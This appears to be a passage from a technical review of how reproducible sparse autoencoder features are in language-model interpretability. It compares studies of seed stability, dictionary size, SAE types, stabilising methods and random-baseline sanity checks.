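Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, reach the opposite conclusion by breaking down small SAEs' latents into those of a large one. One latent in an SAE with 4,096 latents fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. An SAE with 131,072 latents had separate latents for these three meanings. On their account, the small SAE's latent is a "molecule", and the large SAE's latents are closer to atoms.

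If activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, the true dictionary is provably the only efficient one. Any dictionary with fewer directions must activate at least twice as many directions as the true one on some inputs. No other dictionary, whatever its size, can use fewer active directions than the true one.

The nine colour-and-shape latents need only one active latent per picture where the original six need two, but they don't contradict the theorem, because it also assumes that every combination of features occurs, in strengths that vary freely. In the example, no picture is both blue and red, and every blue is equally blue. If some blue squares were paler than others, a picture might have strength 0.5 for blue and 1 for square. That point is not on the line through the origin and (1, 1), so one "blue square" latent could no longer reconstruct it. Whether combinations threaten uniqueness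 depends on how freely the network's features vary, which nobody has measured for a whole language model.

Real SAEs are too small to hold every feature, so Peng and colleagues prove a second result, the recovery principle. With a suitable number of active latents, a small SAE should recover the most common features, and larger ones should keep these and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size, though the SAEs in their simulations recovered many more.

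They then tested the principle on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents and looked for directions with a cosine of at least 0.7.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Directions of a 4,096-latent SAE with a match in all five larger SAEs | 73% and 69% for the two models |
| The same, matching by activations instead of directions | 60% and 66% |
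| Directions shared by SAEs trained on different sets of texts | 26–59% |
| Directions of greatest variance shared by the same sets of texts | at most 15%, usually about 1% |

Chance cannot explain the first row, because the closest of 131,072 random directions in 3,072 dimensions would typically have a cosine below 0.1 with any given latent. The last two rows suggest that similar texts are not the only cause of the overlap. Still, a latent that persists may not be an atom, because SAEs of every size could share a bias towards the same mixture. Embedding models may also differ from the middle layers of a language model, which Leask and colleagues studied.

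The most informative test concerns broad features that disappear as dictionaries grow. In the smallest SAE, one latent fired on nearly all words starting with "a", including 96 percent of those starting with "ab" and 88 percent of those starting with "ap". In an SAE with 2,048 latents, the best latent for "a" fired on only 24 percent of the "ab" words and 34 percent of the "ap" words, because narrower latents fired instead. The broad latent returned in the largest SAEs, which would not happen if larger dictionaries only ever became finer. It never disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest.

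That result supports Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's view that many odd latents come from allowing too few to be active. It also weakens the inference from GPT-2 small, where Leask and colleagues' SAEs activated about 40 latents per token at every size from 1,536 upwards. Some of the splitting they saw might have disappeared with a higher limit, but nobody has tested this on their SAEs. I don't think two embedding models settle the dispute, but it is no longer safe to assume that larger dictionaries are just finer versions of smaller ones.

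When one feature implies another, even Peng and colleagues' theory determines only which inputs each latent fires on, not the latent's direction. Suppose jazz passages are always also music passages, "music" has the direction (1, 0), and "jazz" adds (0, 1). A jazz passage is then at (1, 1). Another dictionary could use (−2, 1) for jazz and activate "music" with strength 3 on those passages, since 3 × (1, 0) + (−2, 1) is also (1, 1). Both dictionaries have one latent that fires on all music and one that fires only on jazz, but the cosine between the two jazz directions is 0.45, so comparing decoder directions would show a mismatch.

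### Concepts that are not single directions

All these results assume that a feature is a direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts that vary continuously and lie on curves or curved surfaces, known as manifolds. In Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week form a loop, and colours form a bowl-like surface arranged by hue and lightness. The shapes affect what the model does. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the probabilities of its answers also changed smoothly.

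An SAE can represent such a shape, for example a circle in a plane, in two ways. A small group of latents can span the plane and fire together at every point, with strengths that give the position on the circle. Two latents are enough if their coefficients can be negative. Alternatively, many latents can tile the circle, each firing only on its own stretch.

Neither the compact group nor the tiles give a unique set of latents if the data spread evenly around the circle. For the compact group, any two perpendicular directions in the plane work. The absolute coefficients add up to 4/π on average, about 1.27, for every such pair, so sparsity doesn't favor one over another, as with the data spread in all directions. For the tiles, rotating the whole set by any angle leaves the average error unchanged. If seven evenly spaced latents cover the circle, one active at a time, and a second run puts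 its seven halfway between them, each new latent has a cosine of 0.90 with two old ones. At a threshold of 0.7, it would count as the same as either, although the two sets divide the circle at different places.

Real concepts may be less symmetrical. The days of the week form seven clusters, which favours SAE latents centred on those clusters, and Bhalla and colleagues found latents selective for single days. For calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit, so they fired on every tenth year, and others responded to the decade.

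Bhalla and colleagues prove that an ideal sparse decoder will use a compact group if the dictionary contains one, the dictionary's directions do not overlap too much and the error is small. For a shape that needs k dimensions, every cosine between latents must be below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a circle. They then built artificial data from 48 known shapes in 128 dimensions, including circles, spheres and spirals. SAEs came closest to compact groups with about four active latents. When fewer latents were active, each shape was split among unrelated groups of latents, and when more were active, many redundant latents fired at each point.

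On Llama 3.1 8B, five types of SAE needed many more latents per concept than the concept's shape has dimensions. The SAEs mixed the two ways of representing the shape, with partly redundant latents that each covered a local region of it. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this could explain why dictionaries change between runs, since different sets of latents can describe the same shape equally well. They did not test this by comparing seeds, and they do not claim that all of a network's activations are sums of such shapes.

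If a concept does lie on a plane or curved surface, that surface may be unique even though more than one set of latents can represent it. Researchers would then have to match groups of latents between runs, and decoder directions are a poor guide to which latents belong together. For colours, days and temperatures, Bhalla and colleagues could not recover the groups from the cosines between decoder directions. They did much better using which latents fired together and which excluded each other.

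## What returns when only the random seed changes

Researchers can train several SAEs on the same layer and count the latents that recur across runs, even without knowing whether the layer has one correct dictionary. In the strictest version of this test, every run uses the same text in the same order and only the initial weights differ, so any disagreement must come from that difference.

### Two runs, then nine

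Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs on the output of the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens. By the paper's strict rule for counting a latent as shared, the two SAEs shared 42 percent of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent.

Most latents either had a close counterpart in the other run or had nothing similar. The average similarity was 0.72 when the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on a partner and 0.33 when they disagreed.

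Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35 percent of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42 percent chance of appearing in each new run, only about 1 percent would be missing from all eight (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013), so some latents must return nearly always and others almost never. The share found in only one run fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero.

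A test like this works only if the runs start from different weights, so Paulo and Belrose's warning about shared seeds applies here. Google DeepMind used one seed for all of Gemma Scope, its public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, so a seed test on one of them requires training a second SAE from a new seed.

### Reappearance probability

With only two runs, nobody can tell whether 42 percent of latents always return or every latent returns 42 percent of the time. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained enough SAEs to separate these possibilities. They made 96 runs on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active on a token. They picked one run as the anchor and looked for each of its latents in the other 95. A latent counted as present in another run if any decoder direction there had a cosine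 similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. The estimated reappearance probability of latent i is then

p̂ᵢ = (number of other runs that contain a counterpart of latent i) / 95.

Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if this number is at least 0.95, which means 91 or more of the 95 runs, and unstable if it is at most 0.05, which means four or fewer. In their main experiment, 52 percent of latents were stable and 10 percent were unstable. The distribution is heaviest at the two ends, but the remaining 38 percent of latents fall between the cutoffs. The average probability across all latents was about 0.75, so the ones in between must return in roughly 60 percent of runs on average.

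Estimating how often a single latent returns takes more runs than estimating an average over thousands of latents. Song and colleagues found that two or three runs gave a steady estimate of PW-MCC, which is such an average. For a single latent that returns half the time, three runs give only two comparisons, and the standard error of its estimated probability of returning is 0.35, compared with 0.05 for 95 comparisons.

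When Gerasimov and colleagues varied training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share of latents dropped early and then levelled off at about 8 percent, while the stable share kept rising slowly. The stable share collapsed when GPT-2 was untrained, so the stable latents also depend on what the network has learned.

### Why the headline numbers differ

The published figures for TopK SAEs look hard to reconcile.

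| Study | Network and layer | Latents | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, layer 6 | 32,768 | encoder and decoder both match at 0.7 | 42% of latents |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | encoder and decoder both match at 0.7 | 30% of latents |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 small, layer 7 | 16,384 | decoder matches at 0.7 | 75% of latents, average pair of runs |
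| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 16,384 | average decoder similarity | 0.82 |
| Song and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 65,536 | average decoder similarity | 0.79 |

Part of the gap arises because PW-MCC gives partial credit for imperfect matches, while Paulo and Belrose's rule gives none. Averaging over all latents puts their Pythia SAEs roughly on the PW-MCC scale. The average is 0.72 for latents whose matchings agree and 0.33 for the rest. At least 42 percent of latents are in the first group, so the overall average must lie between 0.49 and 0.72. This range is closer to 0.82 than 0.42 is, but still below it, so the SAEs themselves must also have differed.

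The two studies differed in several important ways. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell when they added latents or let more of them be active, and their SAEs had twice as many latents as Song and colleagues' Pythia SAEs. They also studied the output of a feed-forward layer, whereas Song and colleagues studied the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Song and colleagues also tried several settings for each type of SAE and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC. For TopK on Pythia-160M, this was 20 active latents, the smallest number in a range that went up to 640. Their 0.82 shows what researchers can reach when they tune for agreement, so it isn't a prediction for SAEs tuned for low reconstruction error.

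The 75 percent from GPT-2 is the figure to compare with Paulo and Belrose's 42 percent, because both describe a pair of runs. The 52 percent is the share of latents that returned in nearly all of 95 runs, which is a much harder test. Gerasimov and colleagues ignored the encoder when matching latents, which can only raise the share that match. They also let several latents match the same partner, but one-to-one matching gave nearly the same set of matched latents.

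Widening an SAE can make it more or less reproducible. When Gerasimov and colleagues went from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the unstable share fell from 22 to 9 percent in layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6 to 47 percent in layer 7 of Pythia-160M. The share also varied with depth. With 16,384 latents, it was only 3 percent in layer 10 of GPT-2, compared with 22 percent in layer 4. In the three layers of Gemma 2 2B that they tested, it was at most 5 percent at every width. These results vary too much for a paper to cite any one percentage as the reproducibility of SAEs in general.

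### Which latents come back

Latents that fire frequently tend to return more reliably. Song and colleagues took matched pairs of latents from two TopK runs on Pythia-160M and grouped them by how often the latents fire.

| Activations per million tokens | Matched pairs | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
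| 26,700 to 592,000 | 33 | 0.96 |

The averages rise from 0.51 to 0.96, but the two extreme groups contain only 160 pairs, about 1 percent of the total. The averages for the other groups run from 0.74 to 0.89. Song and colleagues also classify each pair by the lower of its two latents' frequencies. If a latent has no real counterpart and is paired with an unrelated one, the lower frequency will often be well below its own, so this choice probably exaggerates the trend somewhat.

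The other studies found the same tendency, with exceptions. In GPT-2, stable latents fired on an average of 0.44 percent of tokens and unstable ones on 0.18 percent. Paulo and Belrose found that the rarest latents were the least likely to have a counterpart, but a significant number of unmatched latents fired more often than latents that appeared in all nine runs.

Stable and unstable latents also get different kinds of labels. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model label the latents and kept the labels that predicted activations reasonably well. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of labels for unstable latents and 11 percent for stable ones. Typical unstable latents fired on words that begin with "Tor" or contain "wr". The word "phrase" appeared in 4 percent of labels for unstable latents and 32 percent for stable ones. The stable latents included ones for "no longer" and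 for expressions of purpose such as "so as to". Given only the labels, GPT-5 sorted latents into the two groups with 88 percent accuracy.

A latent can have a good label and still not return in another run, as happened with Paulo and Belrose's latent for formal and legal language. Latents that appeared in more runs had better labels on average, but many that appeared in only one had good labels too. Any single run will therefore miss some easy-to-interpret latents.

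When directions match, their labels usually match as well. Song and colleagues asked a language model to rate the similarity of the two labels in a pair from 1 to 10. Pairs whose directions had a similarity of at least 0.58, which made up 83 percent of the dictionary, averaged 8.3, while the least similar pairs averaged 1.7. Each average comes from only 20 pairs, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

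### Do the unstable latents matter?

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by removing either N randomly chosen stable latents or 4N unstable ones in each trial. They then measured the explained variance, which is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces, and the loss when GPT-2 continued from the damaged reconstruction. Removing the unstable latents barely changed either number, while removing a quarter as many stable ones did much more harm.

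The researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to make up for the unstable latents' lower activity. Stable latents fire only about 2.4 times as often, so the unstable group was active more often in total, but removing it still had less effect.

The result favours people who care more about predictions than about units, because two runs can have different unstable latents and still lose little accuracy on ordinary text. But the experiment measures an average, so a latent that fires on one token in 10,000 could be essential for that token and hardly affect it. This is a concern for anyone looking for signs of rare behaviour such as deception.

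### The same region, different directions

Dictionaries A and B shared no latents but spanned the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for a similar pattern among the unstable latents.

1. Take the decoder directions of all the unstable latents in one run.
2. Find the r perpendicular directions that capture as much of their variation as possible.
3. Check how much of the variation among another run's unstable latents the same r directions capture.

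They captured nearly as much in the second run as in the first. A simple classifier trained to recognise one run's unstable latents from their decoder directions also worked about as well on another run. The individual directions change with the seed but occupy mostly the same part of the space.

This shared region is large, however. Gerasimov and colleagues estimate that the unstable latents effectively use about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions (59 to 65 percent), while an equal number of stable latents use about 620. A random 450-dimensional subspace would capture around 59 percent of the variation in directions spread evenly through the whole space, so substantial overlap is inevitable. One run's directions also work nearly as well for another run as for their own, which is stronger evidence that the runs share a region.

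Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether a shared region could cause instability by building data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time, while latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

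A quarter is roughly what chance would produce for a single pair of directions in a plane. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so to match, a random direction has to fall within 46 degrees on either side of the other, a 92-degree window out of 360. The SAEs found the plane more reliably than chance would, but not the particular directions in it.

Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this shows one way instability can arise, not that every unstable latent in GPT-2 arises this way. This fits Bhalla and colleagues' suggestion that different sets of latents can describe the same shape equally well. Where that is the explanation, a researcher will find that the result fails to replicate when comparing latents one at a time but replicates when comparing the spaces they span.

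### Matching directions, different activations

Conversely, two runs can learn similar decoder directions but differ in which latents fire on a given token. Nelson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents on layer 12 of Pythia-160M. The matched decoder directions had an average similarity of 0.81, about the same as in Song and colleagues' experiments. But on the same token, the latents active in both runs made up only 40% of those active in either.

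Each run activated 40 latents per token, so an overlap of 0.40 means that about 23 were the same and 17 were different. The differences were mostly among weak activations. If all active latents had fired with equal strength, 17 mismatches on each side would have put the two codes about 0.93 of a code's length apart, but the measured distance was 0.49. One likely reason is that a TopK encoder keeps only the 40 strongest latents, so when the fortieth and forty-first are almost equally strong, a tiny difference between runs can decide which one fires.

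How much this matters depends on how researchers use the codes. The strongest activations agree across runs better than 0.40 suggests. But whether a latent fires at all differs between runs for more than two-fifths of the active latents, even though the dictionaries look similar by PW-MCC.

### Is ReLU or TopK more stable?

Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty agreed better across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity. Song and colleagues found the reverse, with a PW-MCC of 0.82 for TopK and only 0.47 for ReLU on Pythia-160M. Gerasimov and colleagues' results on GPT-2 support Paulo and Belrose, and they also show what the extra stability costs. (JumpReLU, in the last row, learns a separate firing threshold for each latent.)

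| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |

With about 60 active latents, ReLU was far more stable than TopK but reconstructed the activations less well. When the two reconstructed about equally well, ReLU was still more stable but needed 91 active latents, compared with 32 for TopK.

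Dead latents probably explain much of the disagreement with Song and colleagues. Many latents in their ReLU SAEs fired very rarely or never. A latent that never fires learns almost nothing, so its direction depends mainly on the seed, but PW-MCC gives it the same weight as any other. Suppose half of a dictionary were dead, with an average similarity of 0.1, and the other half had an average of 0.85. The overall average would be 0.475, close to the 0.47 that Song and colleagues measured, even though the live half was highly reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues added a loss term that reactivates dead latents.

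Two other differences may have contributed. Song and colleagues' best ReLU setting on Pythia-160M used the strongest sparsity penalty they tried, so a stronger one might have scored higher. Both results in favour of ReLU come from GPT-2, while Song and colleagues used Pythia and Gemma. The gap was smaller on Gemma 2 2B, 0.79 against 0.57. A fair comparison would use one network, match the types on explained variance and leave out dead latents.

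Studies of TopK SAEs more consistently find that fewer active latents mean better agreement across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues raised the stable share from 50 to 62 percent by reducing the number of active latents from 80 to 32. Choosing a setting on this basis would be risky, though. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs with too few active latents learn mixtures of features, and all seeds may learn similar mixtures. Song and colleagues list high PW-MCC with poor reconstruction as a warning sign that the number of active latents is too low.

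### Methods that make runs agree

Several groups have tried to raise agreement. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, replace the encoder with a slower search for the best code. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, penalise large weights. Gerasimov and colleagues combine latents from several runs, and Nelson and colleagues allow activations to be negative. The gains in this table come from different networks and measures, so they cannot be used to rank the methods.

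| Method | Gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding for each input (Choi and colleagues) | decoder similarity 1.9% and activation correlation 13.3% above the best rival on each | about 10 times the training time of TopK in the largest dictionaries |
| Weight penalty (Jedryszek and Crook) | shared latents rise from under 2% to about 35% of live latents | about 90% of latents die |
| Pooling across runs (Gerasimov and colleagues) | far fewer unstable latents at similar explained variance | several complete training runs |
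| Signed activations (Nelson and colleagues) | decoder similarity from 0.81 to 0.87, overlap of active latents from 0.40 to 0.63 | reconstruction error about 7% higher |

**Sparse coding.** Because one-step encoders often miss the best code, Choi and colleagues search separately for each input x. They look for the non-negative code z that minimises

½‖x − Dz − b‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

They take 30 small steps towards the solution, then adjust the strengths of the active latents without the penalty, because the penalty would make them too small. They update the dictionary only after this adjustment. Another term in the loss pushes apart latents that are very similar and fire on the same input.

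They compared the method with six types of SAE on two vision models and two small language models. Decoder similarity is only slightly higher than with the strongest alternative, so the main benefit is that matched latents fire more consistently. One of their control experiments shows how a consistency score can mislead. On Pythia-160M, leaving out the term that pushes latents apart raised the average decoder similarity from 0.81 to 0.84, but partly because the runs contained less variety, with near-duplicates making up about a quarter of the dictionary.

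With the compute needed for one run of this method, a researcher could train about ten ordinary TopK SAEs and see directly which latents return. Choi and colleagues have not tested the method on models with billions of parameters.

Making the encoder more powerful is also not enough. Nelson and colleagues trained a five-step encoder that raised the overlap of active latents to 0.997 on synthetic data. On Pythia-160M, it had the lowest reconstruction error of their four variants but also the lowest overlap, 0.375. They suspect that the best solution is hard to find through training.

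**Weight penalties.** Jedryszek and Crook added a small penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. With 40 active latents per token, only 1,699 of the 16,384 latents survived. The percentage of shared latents was bound to rise with so few left, but their number seems to have grown too, from under 330 to roughly 600. The starting point was very low compared with the 42 percent that Paulo and Belrose found without any penalty, using the same strict rule on a larger model from the same family.

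Jedryszek and Crook also report that steering worked about twice as often, with the success rate rising from 6.3 to 13.0 percent. A language model judged success by whether the steered text had moved towards the latent's label. However, these rates count only latents with a valid label. All 300 latents sampled from the ordinary SAE had one, but only 185 of the 300 from the penalised SAE did. If the unlabelled latents count as failures, the penalised SAE's rate falls to 8 percent, and most of the improvement disappears. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mainly selects a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with about as many latents as survived the penalty would learn similar features. They have not yet made that comparison.

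Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder directions from several runs, removed near-duplicates and estimated how often each remaining direction reappears. They initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 most reproducible directions and trained it briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. A probe using the best single latent for each task scored 0.673, up from 0.656. The score on targeted probe perturbation fell from 0.107 to 0.090, but Chanin found much larger differences between repeated runs of a similar test.

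Agreement is high here partly because the method keeps only features that have already recurred. A stricter test would build two SAEs from separate pools and compare them. During the final training, some latents drifted towards less reproducible directions, presumably because these help with reconstruction. Pooling is still attractive for a catalogue of features because it estimates each entry's probability of reappearing.

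Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues developed for vision models, tie every dictionary direction to typical activations found by clustering the data, so the directions have less freedom to vary between runs. Nelson and colleagues report that this made dictionaries more stable in the original work. On language models, Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction, and Choi and colleagues could not get results stable enough to include in their comparison. Better training settings might solve both problems, but no one has yet measured a gain on a language model.

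## Can equal performance arise without a shared finding?

Two SAEs can differ in many of their latents and still reconstruct a layer about equally well. Under the same-predictions standard, that may count as a replication. But if almost any dictionary would have done as well, including one made of random directions, equal performance shows only that the test was easy. Several groups have measured how easy the usual tests are by giving SAEs too little data, freezing parts of them at random values, or training them on the activations of untrained networks.

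### Less data, similar scores

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues studied how much data an SAE needs by training four types of SAE on three language models. They used 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors and compared each SAE with a reference trained on 500 million. The table shows their results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK keeps the strongest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so the number kept per token can vary. The performance scores are for a dictionary of 16,384 latents with about 80 active per token.

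| Activation vectors | Loss recovered | RAVEL editing score | Encoder and decoder pick the same partner | Shared latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.979 | 0.555 | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 0.985 | 0.540 | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 0.985 | 0.578 | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| 500 million (reference) | 0.987 | 0.573 | | |

The percentage of loss recovered understates the gaps between SAEs. The reference fails to recover 1.3 percent of the loss and the smallest SAE 2.1 percent, so the smallest SAE adds about 60 percent more loss than the reference. With 50 million vectors, the SAE adds only about 15 percent more loss than the reference, yet fewer than a third of the latents meet Paulo and Belrose's strict rule for a shared latent. ReLU SAEs shared more of their latents, with the fraction rising from 28 to 47 percent over the same range.

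The last two columns differ because a latent's best available partner may still have a quite different direction. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the small-data latent fired on words about cancer and medical research, while its partner fired on mathematical expressions and code. In a pair above 0.8, both fired on comparatives, such as those followed by "than".

Ghosh and colleagues take the high agreement on partners as a sign that SAEs find recognisable counterparts early. This is doubtful, because agreement can be high without any learning. Researchers often start training with each latent's encoder vector pointing the same way as its decoder vector. Matching by encoder and matching by decoder are then the same calculation, so they agree on every latent, even for two random dictionaries.

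The SAEs may also have started from the same weights. Two of the three example pairs in the paper have the same index in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). With independent starts and at least 16,384 latents, the chance of each match would be at most 1 in 16,384. If the starting weights were the same, some of the similarity was there before training.

Two further problems make it hard to say how much the amount of data matters. The comparison lacks a second reference SAE trained on 500 million activations with a new seed, which would show how much agreement is possible with full data. Paulo and Belrose's pairs of fully trained SAEs shared only 30 to 42 percent of their features, so 28.9 percent may not be far below the maximum. The paper reporting the comparison also describes the number of training steps as fixed, but says that training uses each activation once, in batches of 2,048. Five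 million activations fill about 2,400 such batches, compared with 244,000 for the reference, so the SAEs with less data may also have been trained for fewer steps.

The choice of data can also move two performance scores in opposite directions. When Ghosh and colleagues picked activations far from those already selected, instead of picking at random, explanation scores rose in 79 percent of comparisons, while reconstruction tended to get worse. Whether two SAEs perform equally well therefore depends on which score is used.

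### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested four types of SAE on artificial data in which 3,200 known features shared 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. In the first version, all the features were equally common. A feature counted as found if its cosine similarity to a learned feature was at least 0.8. Three of the types explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of these, BatchTopK, found three of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9 percent.

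When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK found 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones.

These SAEs had the wrong features, and they performed worse than SAEs with the right features would have. The data contained no noise, so the true features could have explained nearly all the variance. These SAEs explained only 67 percent, a gap that a same-predictions test with a reasonable tolerance would have detected.

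*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes a case where reconstruction was close to perfect, yet only 0.42 percent of the possible matches occurred across 200 SAEs trained on data from 256 known features. However, the SAEs used 10 to 28 times as many active latents as the true codes, so they would fail a comparison that requires similar sparsity, the condition that rules out trivial descriptions.

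Stronger evidence comes from a real network, Pythia-160M, on which Choi and colleagues compared several methods at the same sparsity, about 32 active latents. One method, MP-SAE, selects latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best explains what is left. It explained the most variance, 96 percent compared with 84 to 91 percent for ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. But its latents were the least reproducible across seeds, with a one-to-one matching score of 0.51 compared with 0.67 to 0.82 for the others.

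### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues then built three versions of each SAE that could not learn properly and tested how well these performed on real activations.

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions are random and stay fixed. Only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder vectors are random and stay fixed, so chance largely determines which inputs make a latent fire. The firing thresholds and the decoder learn.
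- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The decoder directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

They trained these on 500 million tokens and gave them the same tests as ordinary SAEs. The table shows averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and 160 active. Guessing scores 0.5 on probing.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | RAVEL editing score |
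|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The trained SAE and the soft-frozen SAE had nearly the same average explanation score, 0.90 and 0.88 respectively. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30 percent of its latents scoring above 0.7.

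The paper's summary says that the baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. Across all networks, layers and variants, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The remaining comparisons don't establish equality, because three seeds are too few to rule out a meaningful difference.

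Still, the baselines score close enough to the trained SAE to change how a good score should be interpreted. A one-latent probe picks the best of 73,728 latents for each concept, and with so many, some will fit by chance. The frozen decoder achieved 87 percent of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. If two trained SAEs both score 0.72, an SAE with random directions could achieve most of the improvement they share.

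Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs as such. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new type of SAE and looking at the gap on each test separately.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Another control keeps the SAE intact and randomises the network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three kinds of random ones: models with the weights from before training, models with new random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and similar models that kept the trained word embeddings.

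A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, and the descriptions were scored. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest Pythia model, but trained networks had a clearer advantage in the smallest models.

Not everything passed the test. In a further control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained network a new random vector each time a word occurred, even if the word had appeared before, and scores fell to about the level of guessing.

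This control suggests why random networks do so well. A random network still receives the same vector each time a given word occurs, and it passes on much of that information. An SAE can then find a latent that fires on one word, which is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each latent's activity spread across words. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random networks, latents mostly stayed tied to one or a few words.

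Gerasimov and colleagues also scored explanations for their SAEs on an untrained GPT-2. The scores could still be high, even though the share of stable latents had collapsed across a wide range of similarity thresholds. Measuring recurrence across seeds therefore revealed the lack of training when explanation scores did not.

The paper doesn't explain the collapse. One possibility is that an SAE trained on an untrained network has tens of thousands of separate words to represent but only 16,384 latents, with little to favor some words over others, so each run ends up with a different selection.

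### How similar are random dictionaries?

Similarity scores need a baseline too. In three dimensions, a random direction has an average absolute cosine of about 0.83 with the nearest of the three axes. The score of 2/3 for dictionaries A and B is therefore below chance under nearest-neighbour matching.

In higher dimensions, chance gives much less. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. If a latent can choose the nearest of m random directions, the best cosine is roughly

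√(2 ln m / d).

For 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions this is 0.16, and for 65,536 latents in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B it is 0.10. The exact averages are slightly lower. Song and colleagues found similarities of about 0.8 for trained TopK SAEs, which is far higher.

Researchers can't assume such a gap exists. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports every score against the level for random dictionaries. With limited computing power, the similarity between runs was within 1.5 percent of the random level, even though reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving. If the random level were 0.160, for example, the score would be at most about 0.162. Longer training raised the agreement between decoder directions, but agreement between activations and agreement on functional tests lagged behind.

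Work by Korznikov and colleagues suggests how two SAEs could perform equally well without learning the same features. After 5 percent of its training, one SAE explained 80 percent of the variance, compared with 86 percent at the end, but most of its decoder directions had barely moved from their random starting points. A second SAE with another seed would start from different directions, so at that stage both would reconstruct well but share almost no directions.

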